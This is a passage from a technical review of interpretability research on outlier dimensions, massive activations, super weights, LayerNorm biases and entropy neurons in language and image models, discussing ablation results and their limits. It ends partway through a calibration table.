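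They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix $X$ as a sum of simple pieces. For an input $y$ to the matrix, the output is

$$Xy=\sum_j \sigma_j\,(v_j\cdot y)\,u_j .$$

Each piece takes the component of $y$ along $v_j$, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_j$, and writes the result along $u_j$. The entries of $u_j$ determine how much each residual stream coordinate receives. If the $u_j$ of the strongest pieces have a few extreme entries, the matrix can repeatedly send large values to those coordinates.

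The paper counts an entry as a spike if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. In Pythia's strongest piece, 4 of the 7 spikes fall on outlier dimensions, and in the second strongest, 25 of 43 do. The numbers expected by chance are about 0.05 and 0.3. The final LayerNorm's extreme gains and biases also overlap with the outlier dimensions, as an earlier section described. Most of the other models have similar overlaps. In Llama-3 and OPT, however, there is evidence of overlap only for the feed-forward matrix, while in Stable LM 2 the evidence is clearest for the gains.

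The study did not change any parameters, so these overlaps show where large values can enter but not whether the parameters cause them. A strong component of the feed-forward matrix gives a steady output only if $v_j\cdot y$ is steady across inputs. Only the part of an outlier's contribution that comes from the LayerNorm bias is certain to be constant.

### Outliers during Pythia's training

Pythia's developers released copies of the model from many points in training, so Macocco and colleagues could repeat the ablation as the outliers developed.

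| Training step | Outliers | Accuracy (%) | Points lost when zeroed | Different tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 667 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 26.4 | −0.1 | 5,168 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 31.1 | 0.4 | 6,105 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 32.4 | 1.7 | 6,472 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 37.6 | 3.3 | 6,965 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 41.1 | 5.4 | 7,346 |
| 143,000 | 36 | 43.0 | 8.7 | 7,504 |

At step 500, the model already predicted frequent tokens too often, including "the", "that", "and", "not", "a", "be" and "of". Yet it had only one outlier dimension, and zeroing that dimension made no difference. The paper concludes that the model first learned to predict frequent words by other means and later moved this function into the outlier dimensions, which left the other dimensions free to respond to context.

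The later checkpoints support a gradual shift. Between steps 5,000 and 64,000, the number of outliers fell by half while the accuracy lost by zeroing them more than tripled, so the model came to depend more on fewer coordinates. It is less certain that this freed the other coordinates, since a model's predictions become more varied as it learns anyway. Testing this would require comparison with a model trained without outliers. OLMo-2 is the only other model in the set with a full public series of checkpoints, but its outliers already behave at the first checkpoint much as they do in the finished model.

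### OPT, Gemma and Stable LM 2

OPT-13B has the most extreme outliers of the eight models, but zeroing them lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. When the model keeps only these four outlier coordinates, it predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages. But their contributions to the logit of "I" add up to almost zero, even in passages where the full model predicts "I".

With only the outliers kept, OPT's median surprisal is 10.5, close to the 10.8 of a uniform guess over its vocabulary. The logits must therefore be close together, with "I" first by only a small margin. Larger contributions from the other coordinates easily outweigh that margin. So in OPT, a coordinate can be extreme on most inputs after the final normalization and still have little direct effect on the prediction.

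Gemma-2-9B is similar. Its six outliers lie about 17 standard deviations above the mean. Zeroing them lowers performance by 0.4 points, and their contributions to the one token they favour, a space, also sum to nearly zero. The median surprisal is 12.1 when only these coordinates are kept, compared with 12.4 for random coordinates. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the outliers in OPT and Gemma may serve another function, perhaps one closer to that of massive activations.

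OPT and Gemma are also the only two of the eight models with tied embeddings. Since each token's vector serves as both input and output in these models, storing a frequency preference in a few coordinates might have drawbacks. But two models are too few to confirm this explanation, and they differ from the others in further ways. For example, Gemma is the only one of the eight that was trained partly to imitate a larger model.

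Stable LM 2 differs in almost the opposite way. Zeroing its 23 outliers lowers its accuracy by 19.2 points, more than in any other model, but also makes it favour frequent tokens more. It then predicts 1,821 different tokens instead of 8,029, and the slope against frequency rises from 1.27 to 1.72.

Keeping only the outliers in Stable LM 2 gives a median surprisal of 27.8, far worse than the 11.4 for random coordinates. The correct token typically gets a probability of about one in a trillion, so the outliers on their own push strongly towards tokens that are almost never right. None of these tokens appears among the model's favoured tokens, but the paper counts a token as favoured only if the full model also predicts it at least once. The outliers may push towards tokens that the full model never predicts, because its other coordinates cancel the push. Removing the outliers would then leave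 the effect of those other coordinates unbalanced, which could explain both the lost accuracy and the narrower set of predictions. Examining the logits of the tokens ranked first when only the outliers remain would test this explanation.

### Word frequency in the final LayerNorm bias

A model can also store a preference for frequent words in a bias. Kobayashi and colleagues removed the bias of the last LayerNorm from two sizes of BERT and four of GPT-2. They then ran the models on 5,000 texts and averaged each model's predicted probabilities over all positions. They measured how far this average was from the word frequencies in the model's training data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

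| Model | Divergence with the bias | Divergence without it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Removing the bias made frequent words less probable and rare words more probable. The bias therefore acts in the same direction as the outliers in Pythia and the four models like it. In GPT-2 small, the amount that the bias adds to a token's logit correlates with the token's frequency at 0.78. This estimate is more reliable than one based on WikiText, because Kobayashi and colleagues counted words in reconstructions of the original training data.

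The bias also adapts to new text. Further training GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers raised the bias's correlation with word frequency in the abstracts from 0.38 to 0.62, and slightly lowered its correlation with word frequency in the original data, from 0.78 to 0.73.

BERT has a separate output bias for each token, which could store that token's frequency. Removing these biases raised the divergence in BERT-base only from 0.20 to 0.23, so the LayerNorm bias stores more of the frequency information. The LayerNorm bias has 768 numbers and can affect thousands of tokens because frequent tokens share a direction in the space of token vectors. Before LayerNorm adds the bias, BERT-base's hidden states are almost at right angles to this direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, so almost all of the preference for frequent tokens comes from the bias.

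The bias matters less in the larger GPT-2 models. Removing it raises GPT-2 small's perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9, but GPT-2 XL's only from 11.4 to 12.1. The XL model's predictions match the training frequencies just as closely as the small model's, so most of its push towards frequent tokens must come from elsewhere. Outlier dimensions could supply some of it. In Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, which have no bias at this stage, the outliers provide a nearly constant push towards frequent tokens.

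In Pythia, which has both a LayerNorm bias and outliers, the two explanations overlap because zeroing an outlier after LayerNorm also removes the bias at that coordinate. To separate them, one could zero only the biases at the 36 outlier dimensions and compare the drop in accuracy with the 8.7 points lost from zeroing the entire coordinates.

### Opposite results in BERT and Llama-7B

Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicts frequent tokens more often without its outliers. They hid 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and had BERT-base fill them in, first with the model intact and then with its outlier coordinates, 308 and 381, disabled. Without those coordinates, the model chose more tokens that were very frequent in the training data and fewer rare ones. RoBERTa showed a similar change.

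Macocco and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and note that the two studies use different kinds of model and different definitions of an outlier. BERT predicts missing tokens from the text on both sides, while all eight models in Macocco and colleagues' study predict the next token from the text before it. Where the ablation was applied may matter more. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the gains and biases at each outlier coordinate in every layer, so the change affected computation throughout the model. The ablation removed the pattern in which many positions attend to the same special tokens, for example, and disabling coordinate 381 did the most harm in layers 4 to 6, well before the output.

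A model that has lost much of its ability to use context will tend to predict frequent tokens. After the ablation, BERT still has its output bias and nearly all of the last LayerNorm's bias, which both push it towards these tokens. The rise in frequent tokens can therefore be a side effect of damage in earlier layers, even if the outliers do not oppose frequent tokens at the output. This explanation fits coordinate 381 better than coordinate 308, because removing 308 hurt predictions more in the later layers. BERT also applies a dense layer before scoring tokens, so its outliers never multiply the token vectors directly.

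A single weight can have a similar effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight to zero in an early feed-forward layer of Llama-7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language tests fell from 70% to 35%. Zeroing 7,000 of the largest other weights lowered accuracy only to 69%. This "super weight" produces one of the massive activations described earlier, which shrinks by 75% when the weight is removed.

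On average over 500 prompts, removing the weight made "the" about twice as probable, the full stop about five times as probable and the comma about ten times as probable. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, the most probable token was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues infer that super weights suppress stopwords, meaning very common words and punctuation marks that carry little content. In a summary of the work, Apple likewise describes the massive activation as biasing the model away from stopwords.

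When they restored the massive activation but left the weight at zero, accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering about 42% of what the model had lost. Perplexity remained at 721. The massive activation therefore accounts for only part of the weight's effect, and the weight must also act through the smaller values it adds to the same coordinate at other tokens.

Later tests have reproduced the collapse. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the previously published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Zeroing weights chosen by size alone in five other models had no measurable effect. Size alone evidently does not make a weight critical, although their method may have missed critical weights in those models. Perplexity does not measure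 which tokens gain probability, so these results do not test the claim about stopwords.

| Study | Component removed | Where | Effect on frequent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macocco and colleagues, five models | Last-layer outlier dimensions | After the last layer | Fewer predictions |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Final LayerNorm bias | After the last layer | Lower probability |
| Puccetti and colleagues | Outlier gains and biases | Every layer | More predictions |
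| Yu and colleagues | One super weight | Early layer | Higher probability |
| Macocco and colleagues, Stable LM 2 | Last-layer outlier dimensions | After the last layer | Stronger preference |

The first four rows are compatible if removing a component at the output removes its direct push towards frequent tokens, while damage in earlier layers weakens the evidence from context and leaves the model closer to its default distribution. "Suppressing stopwords" would then be a consequence of using context well, not a separate function of the super weight. One test would be to damage Llama-7B's predictions as much as removing the super weight does, but by other means, such as adding noise to an early layer. If stopwords became more probable by similar amounts, the super weight would have no special connection to them. Stable LM 2 would remain an exception, because removing its last-layer outliers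 cannot damage any later layer.

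## Class decisions that rest on single dimensions

A coordinate that has the same value on every input can favour "the" over rarer tokens, but it can't help distinguish a positive review from a negative one, because it adds the same amounts to the class logits each time. Only coordinates that vary can separate inputs, and some outlier dimensions do vary. In a few fine-tuned models, the most variable outlier dimension alone can be used to classify text almost as well as the full model does. This shows that the dimension carries information about the class, but not that the model's decision depends on it.

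### One coordinate and one threshold

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight language models of at most 410 million parameters on five two-class tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its variance across inputs was at least five times the average, then selected the outlier with the highest variance. This definition excludes coordinates that are large but constant, which Macocco and colleagues' definition would include.

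Let $x_k$ be the value of the chosen coordinate for an input and $\mu_k$ its mean over 500 training examples. The rule is

$$\text{predict class 1 if } x_k>\mu_k+\epsilon,\ \text{otherwise class 0}.$$

Rudman and colleagues tried every $\epsilon$ from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, with both assignments of the two classes, and kept the version that was most accurate on the training data. They compared it with the full model on validation data and averaged the results over four random seeds. The table gives percent accuracy on QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence answers a given question.

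| Model | Full model | One coordinate | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 91.4 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 2.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 85.4 | 82.9 | 2.5 | 3.0% |
| ALBERT | 91.3 | 88.2 | 3.1 | 3.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 80.1 | 62.9 | 17.2 | 21.5% |
| BERT | 90.1 | 69.7 | 20.4 | 22.7% |
| DistilBERT | 86.5 | 66.1 | 20.4 | 23.5% |
| RoBERTa | 92.8 | 59.7 | 33.1 | 35.7% |

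The paper reports relative loss, which is the lost accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy. This measure makes the failures look milder than they are, because guessing already scores about 50%. A rule with no information would have a relative loss of only 46% in RoBERTa.

QNLI is also one of the more favourable tasks for the rule. Averaged over all five tasks, the relative loss is 2.9% for GPT-2, 6.1% for ALBERT, 7.5% for Pythia-160M and 11.4% for Pythia-410M. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the rule for Pythia-410M scores 47.7%, which is worse than guessing, while the full model scores 71.9%. A small loss can also be misleading. Pythia-70M loses only 2.1% on RTE, but its full model scores just 55.1%, which is only slightly better than guessing.

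The perfect result for Pythia-410M deserves some caution. All of this model's accuracies are multiples of 1/128, up to rounding, which suggests that each comes from only 128 evaluations, perhaps 32 per seed. With so few evaluations, an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

In BERT and RoBERTa, the most variable coordinate predicts the label poorly, but another coordinate predicts it well. When Rudman and colleagues applied the rule to every coordinate, the best one reached 89.7% accuracy on QNLI in BERT and 91.8% in RoBERTa, within about a point of the full models. These figures are probably a little high, since each is the maximum of several hundred scores, but a single coordinate is clearly enough to predict the label well in both models. In Pythia-70M, even the best coordinate reached only 67.5%.

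### How the label gets into a coordinate

Rudman and colleagues also found that a coordinate's variance correlates strongly with how well it classifies on its own. Part of this correlation would arise whatever role outliers played before fine-tuning. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with means $m_0$ and $m_1$ at some coordinate and variance $s^2$ within each class. The total variance is then

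$$\mathrm{Var}(x_k)=s^2+\frac{(m_1-m_0)^2}{4}.$$

If an ordinary coordinate has a variance of 1 and fine-tuning moves its class means to −3 and 3, its variance rises to 10, and it now counts as an outlier. If the values within each class are normally distributed, a threshold at zero classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly. In this case the coordinate is an outlier because it encodes the label.

The threshold search uses steps of 0.5, which may strengthen the correlation further. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first thresholds on either side of the mean are 2.5 standard deviations away, so the search can barely adjust the rule. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 20, each step is only 0.025 standard deviations, which allows much finer adjustment.

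Fine-tuning created many outlier dimensions in some models. BERT had 2 before fine-tuning and 62 afterwards, counted across all tasks and seeds, and the highest variance among them rose from 0.10 to 4.87. In RoBERTa, the highest variance rose from 0.02 to 13.45. The original outliers may well persist, as the paper stresses, but most of the outliers in the fine-tuned BERT models are new.

GPT-2 differs in that its outlier dimensions existed before fine-tuning. The three largest remained the three largest afterwards, but their variance increased and their means fell. The average variance of the top dimension rose from 619 to 3,512. Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing such dimensions in the pretrained model had very little effect on its next-token predictions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have given an existing dimension a new use and made its value less constant.

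The label may end up in the top coordinate because that coordinate already varied widely before fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of about 25. If an optimizer such as Adam first changes every entry of a class vector by about the same amount, the change at this coordinate affects the logits about 25 times as much as the change at a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. Using a large, variable coordinate would then be the fastest way to separate the classes. Fine-tuning does not always increase the top variance, which fell in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Applying the threshold rule to the same coordinates before fine-tuning would show how much of the class information was already there, but the paper does not report this control.

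### Whether the class vectors use it

For two classes, the prediction depends on the difference between the logits,

$$z_1-z_0=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_{1i}-u_{0i})\,h_i+\text{constant}.$$

The threshold rule uses only $h_k$, whereas the trained classifier multiplies $h_k$ by $u_{1k}-u_{0k}$. If this difference is zero, the coordinate has no effect on the classifier's decision, however well it separates the classes. Suppose that 20 coordinates each have class means of −3 and 3, and that the class vectors weight them equally. Each coordinate alone gives 99.9% accuracy, but the decision doesn't rest on any single one, because zeroing one removes only 5% of the average margin between the logits.

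Rudman and colleagues neither inspected the class vectors nor zeroed the coordinate in the fine-tuned model, so their experiment does not fully support their conclusion that the coordinate's value drives the model's decisions. A more direct test would replace that value with one from an example of the other class and count how many predictions flip. This test would also work for models with a dense layer before the class vectors, where a coordinate's contribution is hard to trace.

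Studies of this kind often find coordinates that encode information the model does not use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the coordinates of multilingual BERT by how much they revealed about grammatical attributes such as number and tense, then changed the top-ranked ones to see whether the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that encoded an attribute overlapped with those the model used, but the two sets were not the same. The rankings that worked best for an outside classifier were worse at finding coordinates that affected the model than a simpler ranking by the difference between class means. This difference is in raw units, so it favours coordinates with large values, which gives some support to the idea that models use such coordinates.

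Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, disabled what they call outlier dimensions in BERT, and accuracy on QNLI fell from 90.8% to 49.9%. Their "dimensions" are individual weights with unusually large updates during fine-tuning, about 0.3% of the encoder's weights. Disabling only the top one in each layer had almost no effect. The experiment shows that these weights matter together, but it isn't the missing ablation because it doesn't show whether any coordinate of the hidden state matters.

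### Outlier features in CLIP

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) looks for outliers in the image vectors that CLIP compares with its class vectors. These image vectors have already passed through CLIP's final projection, so their coordinates are not those of the residual stream. Some of the encoders studied were ResNets, which are convolutional networks rather than transformers, although CLIP's versions end with an attention layer.

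Outliers were detected by computing the kurtosis of each image's vector and averaging it over the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many CLIP encoders trained on large web datasets had an average kurtosis far above 3, the value for a bell curve, while encoders trained only on ImageNet stayed close to 3. Two versions of CoCa, a related image-text model, had values of 12.0 and 15.5. In a vector of 512 entries, one coordinate about nine times the typical size is enough to produce a kurtosis of 12.

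Fine-tuning on ImageNet had the opposite effect to the one in BERT. It lowered CoCa's kurtosis to 3.6 and 4.6, while accuracy on ImageNet rose from 64% to 76% and from 76% to 84%. Good class decisions evidently do not require these outliers. Robustness, meaning how well accuracy holds up on unfamiliar kinds of images such as sketches, fell along with kurtosis. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and diverse training data causes both outliers and robustness, so the link between them does not show that outliers make a model robust.

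Kurtosis describes one vector at a time. It cannot show whether the same coordinate is large for every image or different ones are large for different classes. To connect the outliers to the logits, Crabbé and colleagues stacked the class vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which gives a set of directions $v_j$ with strengths $\sigma_j$. They scored each direction by

$$\text{Importance}(j)=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k\sigma_k}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\cos(v_j,h^{(n)})\right| ,$$

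where $h^{(n)}$ is the vector of image $n$. In the robust CLIP models, one direction scored far above all the others, and the paper describes such directions as crucial to the predictions.

A high score does not establish this, because the class vectors were not centred. Suppose 100 class vectors have length 1 and each pair has a cosine of 0.5. The strongest direction is then their average, and it is ten times as strong as any other. But it adds the same amount to every class logit, which cancels in the softmax. CLIP's class vectors may well share a component like this, since they all come from descriptions with similar wording. Subtracting the average class vector before the decomposition would remove it.

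The pruning experiment also does not show how much accuracy depends on the strongest direction or on the outlier coordinates, because Crabbé and colleagues never removed the strongest direction by itself, or the outlier coordinates. They removed the weakest directions first and found that 80% of them could go without a substantial loss of accuracy in every kind of model they tested, including those without outliers. In a 512-dimensional space, the remaining 20% is still about 100 directions.

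Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) zeroed large coordinates in CLIP in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. They were studying why CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, and found that two coordinates were enough to separate them perfectly. These coordinates vary widely within one type of vector and hardly at all within the other. Their effect on a class decision depends on whether they vary among the image vectors or the text vectors.

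| Across images | Across class vectors | Direct effect on the class logits |
|---|---|---|
| Varies | Nearly constant | Almost the same for every class, so it cancels |
| Nearly constant | Varies | A fixed preference for some classes |
| Varies | Varies | Can favour different classes for different images |

The first row shows that a coordinate can depend strongly on the input without helping to choose a class. The second row is the counterpart of the constant push towards frequent tokens in language models.

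Schrodi and colleagues zeroed the coordinates one after another, starting with those where the average image and the average text differed most, and rescaled the vectors to length 1 each time. Performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered as they removed more. Coordinates of the first type cannot explain the drop in choosing a text for an image, because removing a value that all the texts share doesn't change their ranking, even after rescaling. So at least some of the removed coordinates must have differed between texts. A fixed preference would be enough to produce such a drop, especially if two large preferences had balanced each other and the ablation removed only one.

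### Large activations in small image classifiers

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that large coordinates protect a network from adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input designed to alter the prediction. A ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $w\cdot x+b=0$, and the distance from $x$ to that boundary is

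$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The distance from $x$ to the boundary where the neuron switches grows with a coordinate that dominates $x$, provided the neuron gives that coordinate enough weight. For $w=(1,1)$, $b=0$ and $x=(2,-1)$, the distance is 0.7. If the first coordinate rises to 40, the distance is 27.6, and a small change to $x$ can no longer switch the neuron. The proof covers fully connected networks without normalization. In a transformer, normalization limits how large the coordinate can become, although it also shrinks small changes elsewhere in the vector.

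Fahradyan and colleagues trained three image classifiers: a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, ViT Tiny, on the CIFAR-10 image set, and a larger vision transformer, ViT Small, on a subset of ImageNet. In all three, the largest activations grew as the networks became more robust. The researchers then set the four largest activations in ViT Tiny to zero. Consistency is the percentage of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, and local complexity is the number of neuron boundaries that cut through a small region around an input.

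| ViT Tiny | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.9 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| Four largest zeroed | 59.4 | 21.9 | 62.0 |
| Four random zeroed | 71.7 | 38.8 | 47.2 |

These four coordinates matter much more than four random ones, though the random ones are also far smaller. The sample again seems small, since the percentages in the first two rows fit a test set of 128 images, with 92 correct predictions before the change and 76 after.

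The lost accuracy doesn't show that the four coordinates identify the class. Large activations appear in the early layers of these transformers, so removing them can disrupt later layers as well as the class logits. Zeroing is also a poor test for values that might be constant, as it was for the massive activations in Llama-2-7B. The published experiment did not include mean ablation.

The clearest sign of class-dependent coordinates comes from a much simpler model, a four-layer residual network with 200 units per layer that Fahradyan and colleagues trained to recognize handwritten digits. Just before the last layer, different digits produced large values at different coordinates, while seven examples of the same digit produced them at the same coordinates. In this network, the positions alone could identify the digit. The paper shows this for only three digits and does not test whether zeroing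 one digit's coordinates would make the network fail on that digit alone.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), by contrast, reports that massive activations in language models change little between inputs. Fahradyan and colleagues use the same term for the digit network's coordinates, for large values on ViT Small's classification token, and for values at every token position in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The last group is closer to residual sinks. Mean ablation could help separate these cases, because it would remove the signal from a coordinate that identifies a particular digit but leave a constant coordinate unchanged.

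## Confidence control at the final normalization

A model can become less confident without changing its most likely token by shrinking all its logits by the same factor. Suppose two tokens have logits that differ by 5. Dividing both by 1.09 cuts the gap to 4.59. This raises the loss by about 0.003 if the leading token is correct and lowers it by about 0.41 if it is wrong. Shrinking therefore reduces the average loss whenever the leading token is wrong more than about once in 120 times.

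Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in several language models that adjust confidence through the final normalization. These neurons write to the residual stream along directions that need not be outlier dimensions, but they are the best evidence that trained models use the normalization's shared denominator to control confidence.

### Entropy neurons and the effective null space

A neuron in a feed-forward layer adds $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $n$ is its activation, which depends on the input, and $w_{\text{out}}$ is its fixed output vector. Some neurons in GPT-2's last layer have very long output vectors but seem to have almost no effect on the logits. This is odd, because training penalizes large weights and should shrink a vector that serves no purpose. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) called these "entropy neurons" and found that increasing their activations changed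 the entropy of the prediction more than increasing the activations of other neurons did.

Stolfo and colleagues identified entropy neurons by computing the cosine between each neuron's output vector and every token vector, then taking the variance of these cosines across the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which cancels in the softmax. They selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small that had both a low variance and a long output vector.

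The unembedding matrix explains how a long vector can leave the logits alone. In its singular value decomposition, the strength of each direction measures how much the logits change in total after a step of length 1 along it. Directions with a strength of exactly zero form the matrix's null space. In GPT-2 Small, the strengths drop to nearly zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions. Stolfo and colleagues define the effective null space as the space spanned by the $k$ weakest directions, with $k=12$ for GPT-2 Small and $k=40$ for Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates. With these directions as the columns of $V_0$, the fraction of a neuron's output vector that lies in the effective null space is

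$$\rho=\frac{\lVert V_0^{\top}w_{\text{out}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}.$$

A random vector in GPT-2 Small would have a $\rho$ of about 0.13. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the effective null space, so their $\rho$ is close to 1. The matrix in this calculation includes the gains and has the average token vector subtracted from every row. The effective null space therefore contains directions in which all token vectors have about the same component, as well as directions in which their components are all close to zero.

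Suppose the 768 coordinates have a typical size of 1, which gives a vector of length 27.7. If an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 12 at right angles to it, the length rises to 30.2, and the final normalization divides by a number 1.09 times as large, the same factor as in the opening example. If the added vector were spread evenly over all the coordinates, it would change each one by only about 0.43, so no coordinate would stand out.

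An outlier dimension could still control confidence in the same way. If its final gain is close to zero, or if all token vectors have nearly the same entry in that dimension, its axis lies in the effective null space. Stolfo and colleagues did not compare outlier axes with this null space, but doing so would only require computing $\rho$ for each outlier dimension's axis instead of for a neuron's output vector.

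The geometry also allows an entropy neuron to raise confidence. The squared length after the neuron writes to the residual stream $x$ is

$$\lVert x+n\,w_{\text{out}}\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+2n\,(x\cdot w_{\text{out}})+n^2\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 .$$

If $x$ already has a component in the opposite direction, the middle term is negative and the vector can get shorter. This may be why two of GPT-2 Small's six entropy neurons, 584 and 2123, slightly lower the entropy in repeated text while others raise it.

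### Direct and normalization-mediated effects

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its average activation and recorded the absolute change in loss at each token. The average change with the LayerNorm denominator free to move is the total effect, $TE$, and the average with a frozen denominator is the direct effect, $DE$. The proportion that depends on the normalization is

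$$1-\frac{DE}{TE}.$$

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small had much larger total effects than direct effects, while the two were nearly equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The share of the entropy neurons' total effect that depended on the normalization was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

These proportions are approximate, because a neuron's two effects can oppose each other. If a neuron's direct effect raises the loss by 2 and the change in the denominator lowers it by 1, the formula gives −100%. The difference between model families is still large enough to matter. Pythia has some of the best-documented outlier dimensions, but its entropy neurons have a mostly direct effect.

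Dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, may explain part of the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest, so its effective null space was more distinct. They suggest that dropout leads the model to store information redundantly, which would leave some directions unused. They did not test whether entropy neurons become stronger as a result.

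### Hedging in repeated text

Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer is a clear example of how a model uses this mechanism. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model already predicted well and rose on tokens it got confidently wrong. In one text, the model assigns a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", as in "mesotherapy", but a different token follows. The neuron is active at that position and limits the loss.

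Repeated text is useful for studying such hedging, because a model becomes very confident when it recognizes a repetition. GPT-2 Small recognizes repetitions with induction heads, attention heads that find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and capped neuron 2378 during the repetition, which reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated six-token sequences, the entropy fell by up to 20%.

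They then made the strongest induction head attend only to the first token, as such heads do when they have nothing to copy. The neuron's average activation dropped from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced that head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. The average has no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

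### Token frequency neurons

A second group of neurons changes confidence by favouring or suppressing tokens according to their frequency. Stolfo and colleagues studied them mainly in Pythia-410M, whose training text is public. They found that the less confident the model was, the closer its prediction was to the overall token frequencies.

Let $v_t$ be the logarithm of token $t$'s frequency, minus the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary. A token frequency neuron acts largely by adding a positive or negative multiple of $v$ to the logits. To identify such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each one and then restored the part of the logits that lies along $v$. If $z$ and $z'$ are the logits before and after the ablation, the restored logits are

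$$\tilde z = z'+\frac{(z-z')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v .$$

If most of the change in loss disappears after this correction, the neuron works mainly through token frequency. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, about 60% of the effect of the strongest of these neurons came through this direction.

Neuron 417 in Pythia-410M's last layer moves the prediction towards the token frequencies when it is active, but it does so by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model predicts common tokens too often on average. This doesn't necessarily follow. Let $f$ be the token frequencies and $p$ the model's current prediction. If we subtract $\varepsilon v$ from the logits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $f$ and $p$ initially changes at the rate

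$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\Vert\,p)=\sum_t f_t v_t-\sum_t p_t v_t .$$

The divergence falls whenever the model's current prediction gives common tokens more probability than their average frequency in the text. This happens in any context where "the" is very likely, even if the model's predictions match the token frequencies perfectly on average. The neuron could simply be active in such contexts.

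The neuron also has the opposite effect to the outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B, which raise the logits of common tokens. The two might use the same coordinates, since a neuron can weaken this effect by writing a value of the opposite sign into an outlier dimension. The published analysis covers the combined effect on the logits but does not list the coordinates each neuron writes to.

### GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

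If entropy neurons work by changing the LayerNorm denominator, they should stop working in a model where the denominator is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They kept LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gains and biases, but replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number. Replacing it everywhere at once broke the models, so they changed one normalization at a time while fine-tuning on web text, ending with the final normalization. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model with LayerNorm in place.

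On a filtered subset of The Pile, a large text collection, the models without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference.

The same three entropy neurons had the strongest combination of a long output vector and low logit variance in all versions of GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the fine-tuned control. In the version without LayerNorm, the ablation did not measurably change entropy or loss.

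Part of this result is true by definition. When the denominator is fixed, a neuron cannot act through the normalization, so its total effect equals its direct effect. The experiment also shows that these neurons have no other important route for affecting the output, and that they did not develop one during a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Calibration is a less circular test. It is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

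| Model | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, original | 2.86 | 0.019 |
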